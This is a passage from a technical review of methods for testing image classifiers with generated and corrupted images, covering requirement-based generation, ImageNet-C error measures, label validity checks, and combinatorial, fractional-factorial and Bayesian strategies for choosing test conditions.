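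A HAZOP that follows the path of light is also less likely to identify failures unrelated to visibility. For example, a classifier whose training images show cows only on grass can miss a cow on a beach, even when the cow is perfectly lit and in focus. Testers who start from the checklist should therefore add factors related to the training data, such as backgrounds that usually appear with another class.

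### Written requirements

Written requirements supply factors too, and they also state what the system should do under each condition. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, turn requirements into test images in five steps:

1. They write each requirement as a precondition and a postcondition. For example, if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and less than 10 metres away, the network shall not accelerate. This comes from a Virginia traffic law against following too closely. The 10 metres are less than any distance the law would allow, and the requirement does not demand braking, so a network that violates the requirement certainly violates the law.
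2. They build the precondition from glossary terms, such as "in front" or "in the same lane". Each term is either true or false of an image.
3. They label the training images with these terms automatically. For handwritten digits, a program measures thickness, height and slant. For simulated driving scenes, software works out where each vehicle is relative to the camera. For faces and animals, they put a yes-or-no question about each term to a model that answers questions about pictures.
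4. They select the training images that satisfy the precondition and fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, on them. The method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone. Each requirement gets its own set, which took between 52 and 83 minutes to train on average, depending on the dataset.
5. They generate new images with the precondition as the prompt, run the network on them and check the postcondition.

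Fine-tuning was necessary because the original Flux model produced driving scenes with oncoming cars and a camera that changed height. A looser postcondition simplifies the oracle. For an image of an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, any of ImageNet's 59 bird classes satisfies the requirement, so the tester does not need to know the species.

Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 requirements on digits, faces and driving scenes. The generated images satisfied their preconditions 91.9% of the time overall, but only 82.3% of the time for driving scenes, according to classifiers that the researchers had trained to recognise the glossary terms. Those classifiers make mistakes. Of the real images that met the preconditions, they confirmed 99% for digits and 95% for driving scenes, but only 85% for faces, partly because people had mislabelled some of the faces.

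They measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to the training images by about three quarters for digits and driving scenes. It helped much less with faces, which Flux already generates well, and the distance rose slightly for two of the six face requirements.

The generated images exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, but they calculate these as a share of all tests, not of the failures. One requirement is that the network must accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of its tests failed. The researchers inspected 30 of these failures, and every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network had been right not to accelerate. Although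 all the inspected failures were false alarms, the false positive rate for this requirement was 11.3% by their definition.

They suspected that the generator had not learned to distinguish distances precisely. After they removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data and generated 1,000 new images, only one test failed, and that image was also faulty.

Another requirement, to slow down at a red or yellow light, produced many failures with correct images, often where the red light was far down the road. The researchers suggest that a developer might add a maximum distance to the requirement, in which case the fault lies in its wording rather than the network.

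Fine-tuning for each requirement also needs training images that already satisfy the precondition, and several requirements had fewer than 300. Conditions absent from the data may be the ones most worth testing, but they need a different generator.

### Setting levels and excluding conditions

Some factors have obvious levels, such as the viewpoints front, side and rear. Blur, fog and distance vary continuously, so the tester has to choose the levels. These should be further apart than the generator's error. If the generator can't reliably distinguish 9.5 metres from 10.5, its data can't be used to test a boundary at 10 metres, though it may be accurate enough to compare 5 metres with 20.

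Testing a factor only as absent or present can hide the point at which a classifier begins to fail. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a text-to-image generator in which the strength of snow, fog or an artistic style is adjustable. They train a LoRA for each class and factor, then multiply its additional weights by a scale $s$. A higher $s$ gives more snow. For an image $X(s)$ of class $c$, they define the failure point of a classifier $f$ as the smallest scale at which its answer is wrong:

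$$s^* = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

In tests of more than 40 classifiers, failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many appeared suddenly at a scale of 1.5 when the pictures were turned into cartoons. On pictures that resembled paintings, one classifier outperformed the others at low scales but did worse at high ones, so comparing the classifiers at a single scale would have been misleading.

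The correct label should still be clear at a factor's highest level. In 2022, Le Coz and colleagues added noise and blur to handwritten digits at only the three mildest of five severities, so that most digits remained recognisable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity for photographs because damage that severe often hides the object.

Testers can find this limit by showing people a sample at each level and stopping where they no longer agree on the label. Classifiers can sometimes do better than people, though. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured people on six new kinds of distortion in *LAION-C* and found that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. If the distorted pictures are made from labelled photographs, testers can still score a classifier at levels where people cannot recognise the images. A failure at such a level counts against a classifier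 only if another classifier can do better.

Testers also need to remove impossible combinations. Le Coz and colleagues began the dog study with 1,344 conditions and kept 1,032 after excluding cases such as sunshine at night or snow inside a house. Two rules would remove exactly 312 conditions: no sunshine at night (168), and no weather except sunshine inside a house (144). Under these rules the house appears only on sunny days, so testers cannot separate the effect of being indoors from any effect of daylight.

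Combinations that are rare but possible should stay in the test data, because ordinary test sets lack them. The dog study, for example, rightly kept snow on a beach.

Some images are ambiguous even though the generator followed the prompt. Mozumder and colleagues generated pictures of single insects, and three ImageNet classifiers labelled some of them "daisy" or "cardoon", a large thistle-like flower. One picture showed a moth sitting on a daisy. If a classifier may give only one label, either the insect or the flower is a defensible answer. The tester can accept both labels or rewrite the prompt so that no other object is prominent.

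### Corruption filters and ImageNet-C

The simplest generator is a filter that adds noise, blur or artificial fog to a photograph with a known label. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the best-known collection of this kind, ImageNet-C, in 2019. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) describes it as 15 types of corruption at five severities each, or 75 versions in total. *SwordBench* counts 19 types, because the original work defined four extra ones.

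ImageNet-C has its own error measure. Let $E^f_{c,s}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the five rates and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating an average over all types. The relative corruption error, which Dünkel and colleagues also use, first subtracts the error rate on clean images:

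$$rCE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{c,s} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

For example, a classifier might be wrong on 20% of clean images and on 25%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 55% of blurred ones as the blur increases. The five rates on blurred images add up to 190. If AlexNet's rates are 43% on clean images and 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 90% on blurred ones, its five blurred rates add up to 370. The corruption error is then 190/370, or 0.51, and the relative corruption error is 90/155, or 0.58.

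Both measures are better for ranking classifiers than for finding the conditions under which they fail. A classifier with error rates of 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 90% would get the same two scores. Moderate blur does not affect this classifier, but the strongest blur makes it misclassify most images. A tester should therefore report the accuracy at each severity.

Li and colleagues find that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks are saturating. The large collections of web images used to train these models already contain blur and compression damage, so good scores may reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. This is a serious objection to ImageNet-C as a test of generalisation, but it matters less to a developer who needs to know whether a classifier can handle a blurred lens, because a classifier that learned to handle blur from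 its training data is still reliable on blurred images.

Some corruptions can still be harmful even when average scores are high. *SwordBench* reports that two kinds of noise at severity 4 consistently reduced accuracy across several networks, including CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

### Renderers, generative models and image editing

A 3D renderer, such as the one used by the testing tool 3DB, lets the tester set the exact position of the object, the camera and the lights. The tester can therefore turn a dog around or move it into a forest, whereas filters can only degrade the image. The scene description gives the correct label, as long as the object is in view. However, someone has to supply a 3D model for every class, and Dünkel and colleagues point out that snow and similar weather are very hard to model.

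Generative models learn from examples to produce images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns a list of numbers into an image, and a second network, which learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones; both improve during training. Changing the numbers changes the image smoothly and can deform a digit's shape, which the ImageNet-C filters cannot do, as Le Coz and colleagues noted in 2022. The tester must still work out what each number controls.

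A variational autoencoder offers similar control and is simpler to train, but its images are usually less realistic. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. In text-to-image models, a prompt guides this process, so testers can ask for any factor they can name. They have less control over the strength of the factor unless they add adjustable weights, as *CNS-Bench* does. That benchmark needed a separate set of weights for each combination of 100 classes and 14 factors, or 1,400 sets in all.

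Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured computing times on one graphics card. For ImageNet, a GAN took 15 days to train but then produced an image in 21 milliseconds. Adapting an existing diffusion model to two ImageNet classes took half an hour, but each image took almost two seconds. In the dog study, generating and evaluating pictures for all 1,032 conditions took about 200 hours of graphics-processor time, or nearly 12 minutes per condition.

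Realistic generated pictures can still differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. The diffusion model in the dog study tended to add sunglasses at the beach and umbrellas in the rain. Dünkel and colleagues found that a standard ImageNet classifier was right on only 68% of generated pictures without snow or other disturbances. Adapting the prompts to imitate ImageNet photographs raised this to 74%. A tester should therefore always measure accuracy on a neutral condition made with the same generator, and compare the other conditions with that baseline rather than with accuracy on real photographs.

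Editing a real photograph avoids part of this problem, because most of the picture stays the same. The tester can alter the pixels directly, or use an autoencoder to convert the photograph into a list of numbers, change the numbers slightly and convert them back into an image. The edited image keeps the original's label if the change is small enough. Because the changes must be small, the method only produces images similar to photographs the tester already has.

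| Generator | Control | Realism | Cost | Reliability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption filter | Exact type and severity, but only damage to the signal | Real photograph with artificial damage | Very low | High until the damage hides the object |
| 3D renderer | Exact position, viewpoint and light | Depends on the 3D models; weather is difficult | A 3D model for every class | High if the object is in view |
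| GAN | Continuous, but the controls have no names | Good near the training data | Long training, fast generation | The image can drift into another class |
| Text-to-image diffusion | Any factor that the tester can name | High, with unrequested additions | Little training, slow generation | Depends on whether the image matches the prompt |
| Editing real images | Changes close to the original | High for small changes | A labelled photograph for every test | High for small changes, low for larger ones |

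Filters are the obvious choice for corruptions. For attributes, a renderer gives the most trustworthy labels when 3D models exist, while text-to-image models cover the widest range of conditions but require more checking.

### How often the label is wrong

With generated images, the request to the generator serves as the oracle, so an apparent failure may come from an image that does not match the request. Metzen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad image:

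- An image outside the requested condition shows the right class in the wrong circumstances, such as a dog in sunshine when the prompt asked for rain. It can make a difficult condition look easy, or an easy one look difficult.
- An image outside the class does not show a dog at all. A classifier that correctly answers "not dog" gets a failure for it.
- An image unlike any real one might show a dog with three heads. The classifier's answer to it says little about its behaviour in use.

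Even a small share of images outside the class can account for most of the apparent failures. If 5% of the images show no dog and the classifier is right on 97% of the others, the tester sees failures on 7.85% of all images. The images without a dog account for 5 of those 7.85 percentage points, or 64% of the failures. This share grows as the classifier improves.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge the output of five programs that generate misclassified images. They count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list. A valid image can still have the wrong label, because a program may change a 5 into a clear 6 but keep the label 5.

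Generated images of house numbers often lost their original label. One program, Sinvad, used an autoencoder to alter photographs of house numbers. People accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed the original digit. Averaged over all five programs, 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label. On larger ImageNet photographs, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label for each program tested, though with only 20 images per program.

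Maryam and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 364 people and added diffusion models. Their program starts from an image that the classifier gets right and keeps changing the numbers used to generate it until the classifier makes a mistake. The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. A failure counts as genuine if both reviewers recognised the image as valid and as still showing the original class.

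| Images | Autoencoder: genuine / all failures | GAN: genuine / all failures | Diffusion model: genuine / all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 / 99 | 42 / 96 | 12 / 87 |
| House numbers | 8 / 66 | 15 / 83 | 4 / 95 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 / 39 | 5 / 69 | 37 / 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 / 14 | 23 / 85 | 46 / 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 / 25 | 44 / 99 | 63 / 73 |

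Diffusion models did well on photographs but badly on digits, perhaps because the original model was trained on colour pictures. With smaller steps, the diffusion model found fewer failures among house numbers (66 instead of 95) but more genuine ones (15 instead of 4). A search that pushes harder for errors can therefore be less informative even though it finds more failures.

A tester who generates images from a fixed list of conditions should expect better rates than these. Both studies used programs that search for misclassifications, and such a search can succeed by changing the digit itself, for example from a 5 to a 6. Prompted images are not selected for causing errors. When Metzen and colleagues generated images of cars of different colours and types against various backgrounds, about 89% matched the requested condition according to CLIP. The remaining mismatches are still enough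 to create false failures, so every generated test set needs to be checked.

### Filters, human review and robust averages

The most common automatic check uses CLIP to score how well each image matches a text. In the dog study, Le Coz and colleagues compared every image with the prompts of all 1,032 conditions and kept it only if the requested prompt scored highest. This checks both the class and the condition. But their generator also used a version of CLIP to process its prompts, so the generator and the filter may share some errors, and the filter would then pass the faulty images.

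A filter can also reject good images. Dünkel and colleagues had people label generated images and used them to test a filter based on CLIP. The filter removed 90% of the images outside the class but also 36% of the good ones, disproportionately the hard ones. Under difficult conditions, accuracy fell less on the remaining images than on those people had approved. Without any filter, measured accuracy was much too low because the images outside the class counted as errors.

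Suppose that of 100 pictures meant to show a dog in fog, 20 show no dog, 50 show one clearly and 30 show one that is hard to see. The classifier is right only on the 50 clear pictures, so its true accuracy is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Without filtering, its measured accuracy is 50%. A filter with the error rates above removes 18 of the pictures without a dog and 29 of those with one. If the 29 are chosen at random, measured accuracy is about 60%, close to the true figure. If all 29 are hard pictures, it is 50 out of 53, or 94%, which hides the classifier's failure in fog.

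Dünkel and colleagues therefore combined four tests into a filter that removes an image if at least two of them reject it. Two tests compare the image with a text, and two compare it with its undisturbed version, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. The filter caught 88% of the bad images and discarded 12% of the good ones. In a later check, people found that about 1% of the images in the finished benchmark were outside their class. None of the tests had been trained on ImageNet, which lowers the risk that the filter and the classifiers make mistakes on the same images.

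Another automatic check uses an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data. If the autoencoder reconstructs an image poorly, the check rejects the image as unfamiliar. Riccio and Tonella tested two such checks and found that their decisions matched people's judgements on 78% of images. The checks rejected about two thirds of the digits from one test generator because the backgrounds were not completely black, although people could read the digits. They also rejected black-and-white house numbers that people recognised easily. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including some that people did not recognise as real objects. Testers often want unfamiliar images, so this kind of check can exclude a new condition altogether.

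Human review is the most reliable check, but it is slow and reviewers make mistakes. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two reviewers of each image disagreed on about a quarter to a third of the house numbers, depending on the program. When Mozumder and colleagues re-examined ten face photographs that people had labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair, they found one without glasses and four without wavy hair.

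Reviewing only the failures saves time but misses images that the classifier got right but that don't show the requested condition. If half the "foggy" pictures show clear weather, the classifier may appear to cope with fog when it doesn't. Testers should therefore review the failures and also a random sample of all the images from each important condition. Even if a sample of 30 contains no bad images, up to about 10% of the images for that condition could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

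Metzen and colleagues limit the effect of bad images by using the median loss of each condition instead of the mean. With 16 images per condition, a few that show the wrong object hardly change the median. This is a sensible way to decide which conditions to examine first, but the median is equally insensitive to real failures that affect fewer than half the images. A classifier that is confidently right on 10 of 16 foggy images and wrong on 6 has a low median loss, although its accuracy is 62.5%.

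A second classifier can help settle doubts about whether a generated image shows what was intended. Metzen and colleagues generated images of small orange minivans in a snowy forest, and one network labelled 25% of them as snowplows. Another network made that mistake on only 1% of the same images, which is good evidence that most of them did show minivans. If every available classifier fails on an image, the tester still has to look at it.

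## Deciding which combinations to test

Once the factors and levels are settled, even a short list of factors can produce thousands of conditions. Metzen and colleagues described their minivans by 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds:

$$4 \times 4 \times 13 \times 6 \times 15 = 18{,}720$$

The dog study took about 12 minutes per condition on one graphics processor. At that rate, testing every condition would take 156 days, and adding a sixth factor with five levels would raise that to more than two years. Testers therefore try only some conditions, and their choice determines which failures they can find.

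### Single changes, all combinations and random samples

The simplest plan is to vary one factor at a time. The tester picks a baseline condition, changes one factor, measures the accuracy, and returns to the baseline before changing the next. If factor $i$ has $l_i$ levels, this takes

$$1 + \sum_i (l_i - 1)$$

conditions, or 38 for the minivans. The results are easy to interpret, because only one thing differs from the baseline. But the tester never sees two changes together. A road-sign classifier that copes with rain by day and with dry nights passes every test, even if it fails on rainy nights.

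Testing all combinations leaves no such gaps among the listed factors and levels. It is the best choice when the domain is small or the images are easy to produce, as with blur filters. Le Coz and colleagues measured all 1,032 valid conditions in their dog study, mainly to have a complete record for evaluating strategies that test fewer conditions.

A random sample can be any size. If a failure affects a share $q$ of the conditions, the chance that $n$ random picks include at least one of them is about

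$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a failure affects 5% of the conditions, testing 59 random picks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failing condition. If it affects 0.5%, the tester needs 598 picks for the same chance. The average accuracy in a random sample is also a fair estimate of the average over all conditions, while the average from a search for failures is not.

However, the tester has to choose the combinations at random rather than leave the choice to the generator. Metzen and colleagues prompted a text-to-image model 40,000 times with "an image of a car" and sorted the results into 100 combinations of colour, background and car type. An even spread would give each combination 1% of the images, but the rarest made up less than 0.01%. When they named the combination in the prompt, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images.

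### t-way testing

In t-way testing, every combination of levels of any $t$ factors appears at least once, and with $t=2$ it is called pairwise testing. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but a pairwise suite needs only four:

| Test | Time | Weather | Focus | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | day | dry | sharp | 95% |
| 011 | day | rain | blurred | 95% |
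| 101 | night | dry | blurred | 95% |
| 110 | night | rain | sharp | 40% |

The four tests cover every combination of any two of the three factors: rain, night and blur. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 95% except on rainy nights, when it falls to 40% whether or not the picture is blurred. The test on sharp pictures of rainy nights must reveal the failure. If the classifier failed only on blurred pictures of rainy nights, all four tests would pass, and only a 3-way suite, which here means all eight conditions, would be certain to find the problem.

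Mathematicians call such a suite a covering array. Lanus and Freeman (2025) note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that for a fixed $t$ and a fixed number of levels, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests are enough for pairwise coverage, and ten tests are enough for 126 such factors.

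Adding levels enlarges a test suite much more than adding factors does. Each test contains only one combination of levels for any given $t$ factors, so a suite needs at least as many tests as the product of the $t$ largest numbers of levels. For the minivans, that is $15 \times 13 = 195$ conditions for pairwise testing and $15 \times 13 \times 6 = 1{,}170$ for 3-way testing. Merging similar colours or backgrounds can therefore remove more tests than dropping a factor with few levels.

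The case for a small $t$ comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that tests of 2- to 6-way combinations can find most defects, with suites 20 to 700 times smaller than exhaustive testing would need. *IWCT 2026*, the call for papers for an ICST workshop on the subject, states that pairwise testing is usually not sufficient and that impossible combinations make a suite harder to build. If a rule excludes snow inside a house, the algorithm has to cover "snow" and "house" in separate tests.

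The same small numbers may not hold for neural networks. A line of code typically checks a few conditions, so a few inputs are enough to trigger a fault. A network adds up many small influences, and a failure may require a small contribution from each.

### PromptAttack and the orange minivan

PromptAttack, a method by Metzen and colleagues, applies 3-way testing to image classifiers. It turns each selected condition into a prompt, generates 16 images from each prompt, and ranks the conditions by the classifier's median loss.

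To check that the ranking works, they needed a classifier with a known error. They built one from CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. It labels an image "car" or "truck" according to which of two captions fits better. They then planted an error by adding three captions, for example one for a red car, one for a car in a forest and one for a van. The program takes the worst of the three matches, so the score is high only if the image fits all three, and it counts this score in favour of "truck". With $p$ for the resulting probabilities, it answers "truck" when

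$$p_{\text{truck}} + p_{\text{planted}} > p_{\text{car}}$$

One planted error made the classifier tend to mistake red vans in forests for trucks, with less effect on other cars. The researchers planted 20 such errors, one at a time, and tested all 100 combinations of five colours, five backgrounds and four car types. With 16 images per combination, the planted error ranked at or very near the top, but smaller samples gave worse results.

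The choice of generator mattered a lot. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave much better rankings than two later versions, in whose images the car's colour leaked into the background. Image quality mattered less. Pictures made with five denoising steps were visibly poorer than those made with 20, but still worked well.

This benchmark is good evidence that 16 images can identify a strong failure, but it does not test how to choose conditions, because the researchers tried all 100.

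For the minivans, the researchers used a 3-way suite of 1,230 conditions, 6.6% of the total, and ran five ImageNet classifiers on the images. In the most striking result, ViT-B/16 classified a small orange minivan, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as a snowplow in 300 of 1,000 images. It consistently labelled the vehicle a minivan when the researchers started from a plain rear view and changed only one factor (size, colour, weather or background), so testing one factor at a time would have missed the failure.

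They suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans and more often stand in front of snowy forests, and that a view from behind hides a minivan's lack of a plow. In an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in results among the factors, combinations of at least three factors also accounted for most of the confusion with snowplows. The same condition produced the strongest confusion with snowplows in three of the five classifiers. In the other two, the strongest confusion came from a huge purple minivan in a snowy field and a large black one in a snowy street.

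Testing 3-way combinations guarantees such a discovery only if the failure requires no more than three of the levels. If orange, snow and forest are enough to cause it, every 3-way suite contains a condition that combines them. If the small size and the rear view are also required, a suite includes the right condition only by chance, since it contains about one in 15 of the full combinations.

The researchers also tested pictures of people in 1,371 of 12,150 conditions. They made two classifiers choose between the labels for "human" and "ape". One chose "ape" for up to 25% of the images in some conditions, including old African men with long hair. The other did worst mainly on young Arab women. These error rates are hard to apply to normal use, where a classifier can give other labels. The generated pictures of the old men looked much alike, so the failure may concern a narrower group than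 the prompt describes. But since the two classifiers did worst on different groups, there is good reason to repeat the whole suite for each new model instead of reusing a list of known failures.

Large suites also produce false alarms. If a classifier were 97% accurate in each of 1,230 conditions, about 14 conditions would show three or more errors among 16 images by chance. Weak failures can also go unnoticed, since a condition with a 10% error rate has about a 19% chance of showing no errors in 16 images. Testers should therefore treat the first round as screening and generate new images for the worst conditions, as Metzen and colleagues did with their 1,000 pictures of the orange minivan.

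### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design, which comes from the statistics of experiments, is a balanced selection from all combinations, used to estimate how much each factor changes the result. The effect of a two-level factor is the average accuracy at one level minus the average at the other. In a balanced design, the other factors take each of their levels equally often in both averages.

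The four tests for time, weather and focus form such a design, and they also show its main risk. In the example, the estimated effect of night is

$$\frac{95+40}{2} - \frac{95+95}{2} = -27.5$$

percentage points. Rain gets the same estimate. The estimated effect of blur, however, is +27.5 points, as if a blurred lens helped the classifier. Both blurred pictures happen to avoid the rainy night, so the design cannot distinguish the effect of blur from the joint effect of night and rain. With all eight tests, the estimate for blur would be zero.

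Statisticians grade designs by resolution, which describes which effects a design can't separate. At resolution III, the effect of a single factor may be mixed with the joint effect of two others. At resolution IV, single-factor effects are not mixed with the joint effects of pairs, but the joint effects of different pairs may still be mixed with each other. At resolution V, the joint effects of different pairs aren't mixed with each other either. For five two-level factors, testing 16 of the 32 combinations is enough for resolution V.

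Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes fractional designs for choosing synthetic test images and recommends resolution IV. The paper's example uses five two-level factors and eight tests, but eight tests can achieve resolution IV for at most four factors. With five, single effects are mixed with joint effects, as in the blur example.

Sarkar's audit found the faults he had planted. In one experiment, he had trained a classifier of simple shapes on data in which each shape always appeared at a certain horizontal position and most orientations were missing. But the audit used 5,000 images from a balanced collection, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a handful of selected conditions would have worked. He also analysed each factor separately, and notes that domains with many interactions may need larger designs.

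These designs work well for many factors with two clear levels each, such as blur on or off, but poorly for factors with many levels, such as 13 colours and 15 backgrounds.

### Genetic search and Bayesian optimisation

The strategies so far fix the list of conditions in advance. Le Coz and colleagues instead use each result to choose the next condition. Their loop has three steps:

1. Generate images for the current condition and filter them until 50 remain. This sometimes took hundreds of attempts.
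2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the 50 images.
3. Add the result to the record and use the record to select the next condition.

A genetic search selects conditions by imitating breeding. The program starts with a population of 20 conditions and keeps those on which the classifier is least accurate. It then combines levels from two of them to make a new condition. For example, a blue dog seen from behind on a rainy day in the city and a grey dog seen from the side on a foggy night in the mountains could produce a blue dog seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains. Occasional random changes keep the population varied. *STELLAR* (2026) uses an evolutionary search of this kind to test applications built on language models, with features of style, content and wording errors in place of colour and weather.

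Bayesian optimisation relies on a model that predicts the result of each untested condition. Le Coz and colleagues chose the lasso, a form of linear regression. It predicts the accuracy for condition $z$ as a base value plus one number for each level in the condition:

$$\hat{a}(z) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{colour}} + \beta_{\text{location}} + \beta_{\text{time}} + \beta_{\text{weather}} + \beta_{\text{viewpoint}}$$

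With 8 colours, 7 locations, 2 times of day, 4 kinds of weather and 3 viewpoints, there are 24 such numbers and the base value to learn. The lasso picks them to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(a_i - \hat{a}(z_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum |\beta|$$

where $a_i$ is the measured accuracy for tested condition $z_i$ and the second sum covers the 24 level effects. The second term penalises large effects and sets weak ones to exactly zero, which prevents the model from reading too much into a few results. The search starts with ten random conditions. After that, it always takes the condition that promises the greatest improvement on the worst one found so far.

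The researchers compared four kinds of predictor. Three of them, including random forests, ranked the conditions about equally well. The lasso was best when it had few results to train on, which matters because the early choices determine how much time the search saves.

The researchers had the accuracy for all 1,032 valid conditions on record, so they could replay each strategy by looking up results instead of generating new images. They averaged the results of ten runs.

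Both guided strategies reached low-accuracy conditions much faster than random choice, and Bayesian optimisation was the fastest. The paper gives two figures for how many conditions Bayesian optimisation tested before it had found all 103 in the worst tenth, about 300 (29% of the domain) and about 40% of the domain (413 conditions). At 12 minutes per condition, those tests would take 60 or 83 hours, compared with about 200 for the whole domain. The advantage is large on either figure, because a random sample of the same size would contain on average only 29% or 40% of the worst conditions.

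A guided search also steers toward combinations that the generator renders badly, since a bad image can lower accuracy as much as a difficult one. For example, nearly all the images generated for a front view of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons. The cartoon style disappeared when snow replaced rain in the prompt.

For future work, Le Coz and colleagues suggest first estimating accuracy from 20 images, then using 200 for the promising conditions. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error falls from about 9 percentage points to about 3. Starting with 20 images would let the search cover more of the domain.

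### Is t-way testing no better than random choice?

Le Coz and colleagues also concluded that t-way testing was "not much better than random selection". If this held generally, building a covering array would be wasted effort, but there are three reasons to doubt that it does.

The suite in the paper's most detailed comparison was probably mislabelled. The paper describes it as 3-way testing with 61 conditions. But 8 colours, 7 locations and 3 viewpoints alone form 168 triples, and each needs its own condition, so 61 conditions cannot cover even half of them. A pairwise suite needs at least $8 \times 7 = 56$ conditions, so the 61 were most likely a pairwise suite. Metzen and colleagues used the same software library, and their 1,230 conditions do exceed the minimum for 3-way testing. The paper also reports suites for other values of $t$, but 5-way testing of five factors means testing every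 condition, which leaves nothing to compare.

The comparison also scored each strategy by how low the accuracy was under the conditions it selected and how many of the worst tenth of conditions it included, neither of which t-way testing is designed to optimise. A covering array spreads its tests over the whole domain, so the average accuracy over its tests should be close to that of a random sample. Unlike a random sample, it is certain to include every small combination of values. If the dog study excluded sunshine at night and all weather except sunshine indoors, a random choice of 61 conditions would miss about 20 of the 56 pairs of colour and location on average, whereas a pairwise suite would miss none.

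For the dog classifier, the lasso led the search to all the worst conditions, even though it only adds up separate effects and has no term for combinations. Accuracy must therefore have fallen mostly because several unfavourable levels occurred together and their separate effects added up. In such a domain, a few results can be used to predict the rest, which favours guided search.

The lasso would struggle to find a failure among the dogs like the orange minivan's, where each change was harmless by itself. Suppose the classifier fails on white dogs in snow, which are hard to see, but handles white dogs elsewhere and other dogs in snow. The model would estimate small effects for "white" and "snow" from the early results and predict an accuracy of perhaps 94% for the two together. The search would focus on blue dogs at night and might stop before it tried a white dog in snow. Le Coz and colleagues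 acknowledge that a selection based on learned patterns can miss a condition that is difficult for entirely different reasons than the others.

A pairwise suite would contain at least one white dog in snow. More generally, if a combination of $t$ or fewer factor levels causes a failure regardless of the other factors, a $t$-way suite always includes a failing condition. The tester still needs enough images of that condition to notice the drop in performance.

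A more flexible predictor could learn the effects of combinations, but only after the search had tested some of them. A random forest, for example, can represent the joint effect of white and snow, but it has no basis for predicting that effect until the search has tested a white dog in snow.

### Predicting the combinations that nobody tests

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs every test with at most two corruptions and trains a model to predict the accuracy for three or four. Three corruptions, each left out or applied at one of five severities, give 216 conditions: one with no corruption, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. The tester runs the first 91 and predicts the other 125. With four corruptions, the tester runs 171 of 1,296 conditions.

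If the corruptions acted independently, the accuracy under a combination would be the product of the accuracies under each one. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate corruptions, the expected accuracy under all three is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$. This assumption can be checked against the results for pairs, since the first two corruptions together should give about 0.72. Because real corruptions often interact, Arif and colleagues make the prediction with a random forest that averages the predictions of 100 decision trees.

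The tests covered four image tasks and one language task. The predictions for whole groups of conditions had an average error below 7%, and the method saved roughly 60 to 80% of the classifier runs. It also beat a model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen conditions. However, the error reached 10.9 percentage points in the region where all three corruptions were at severity 3 or higher, which is where a tester looking for failures needs accurate figures.

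The results suggest that pairwise tests capture most of the information about common corruptions, but Arif and colleagues warn that the method can go wrong when three factors have a joint effect that no pair reveals. They recommend a modest number of three-factor tests where a tester suspects such an effect, and found that adding some improved the predictions.

### Measuring the combinations in existing data

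Much of the recent work on combinatorial testing for machine learning examines existing data. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project of the US standards institute NIST with Virginia Tech, develops tools that measure how well a dataset covers the combinations of conditions a system may encounter. NIST argues that measuring this coverage may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate, because coverage of the program's structure does not apply to many machine learning components.

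Lanus and Freeman illustrate the measure with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

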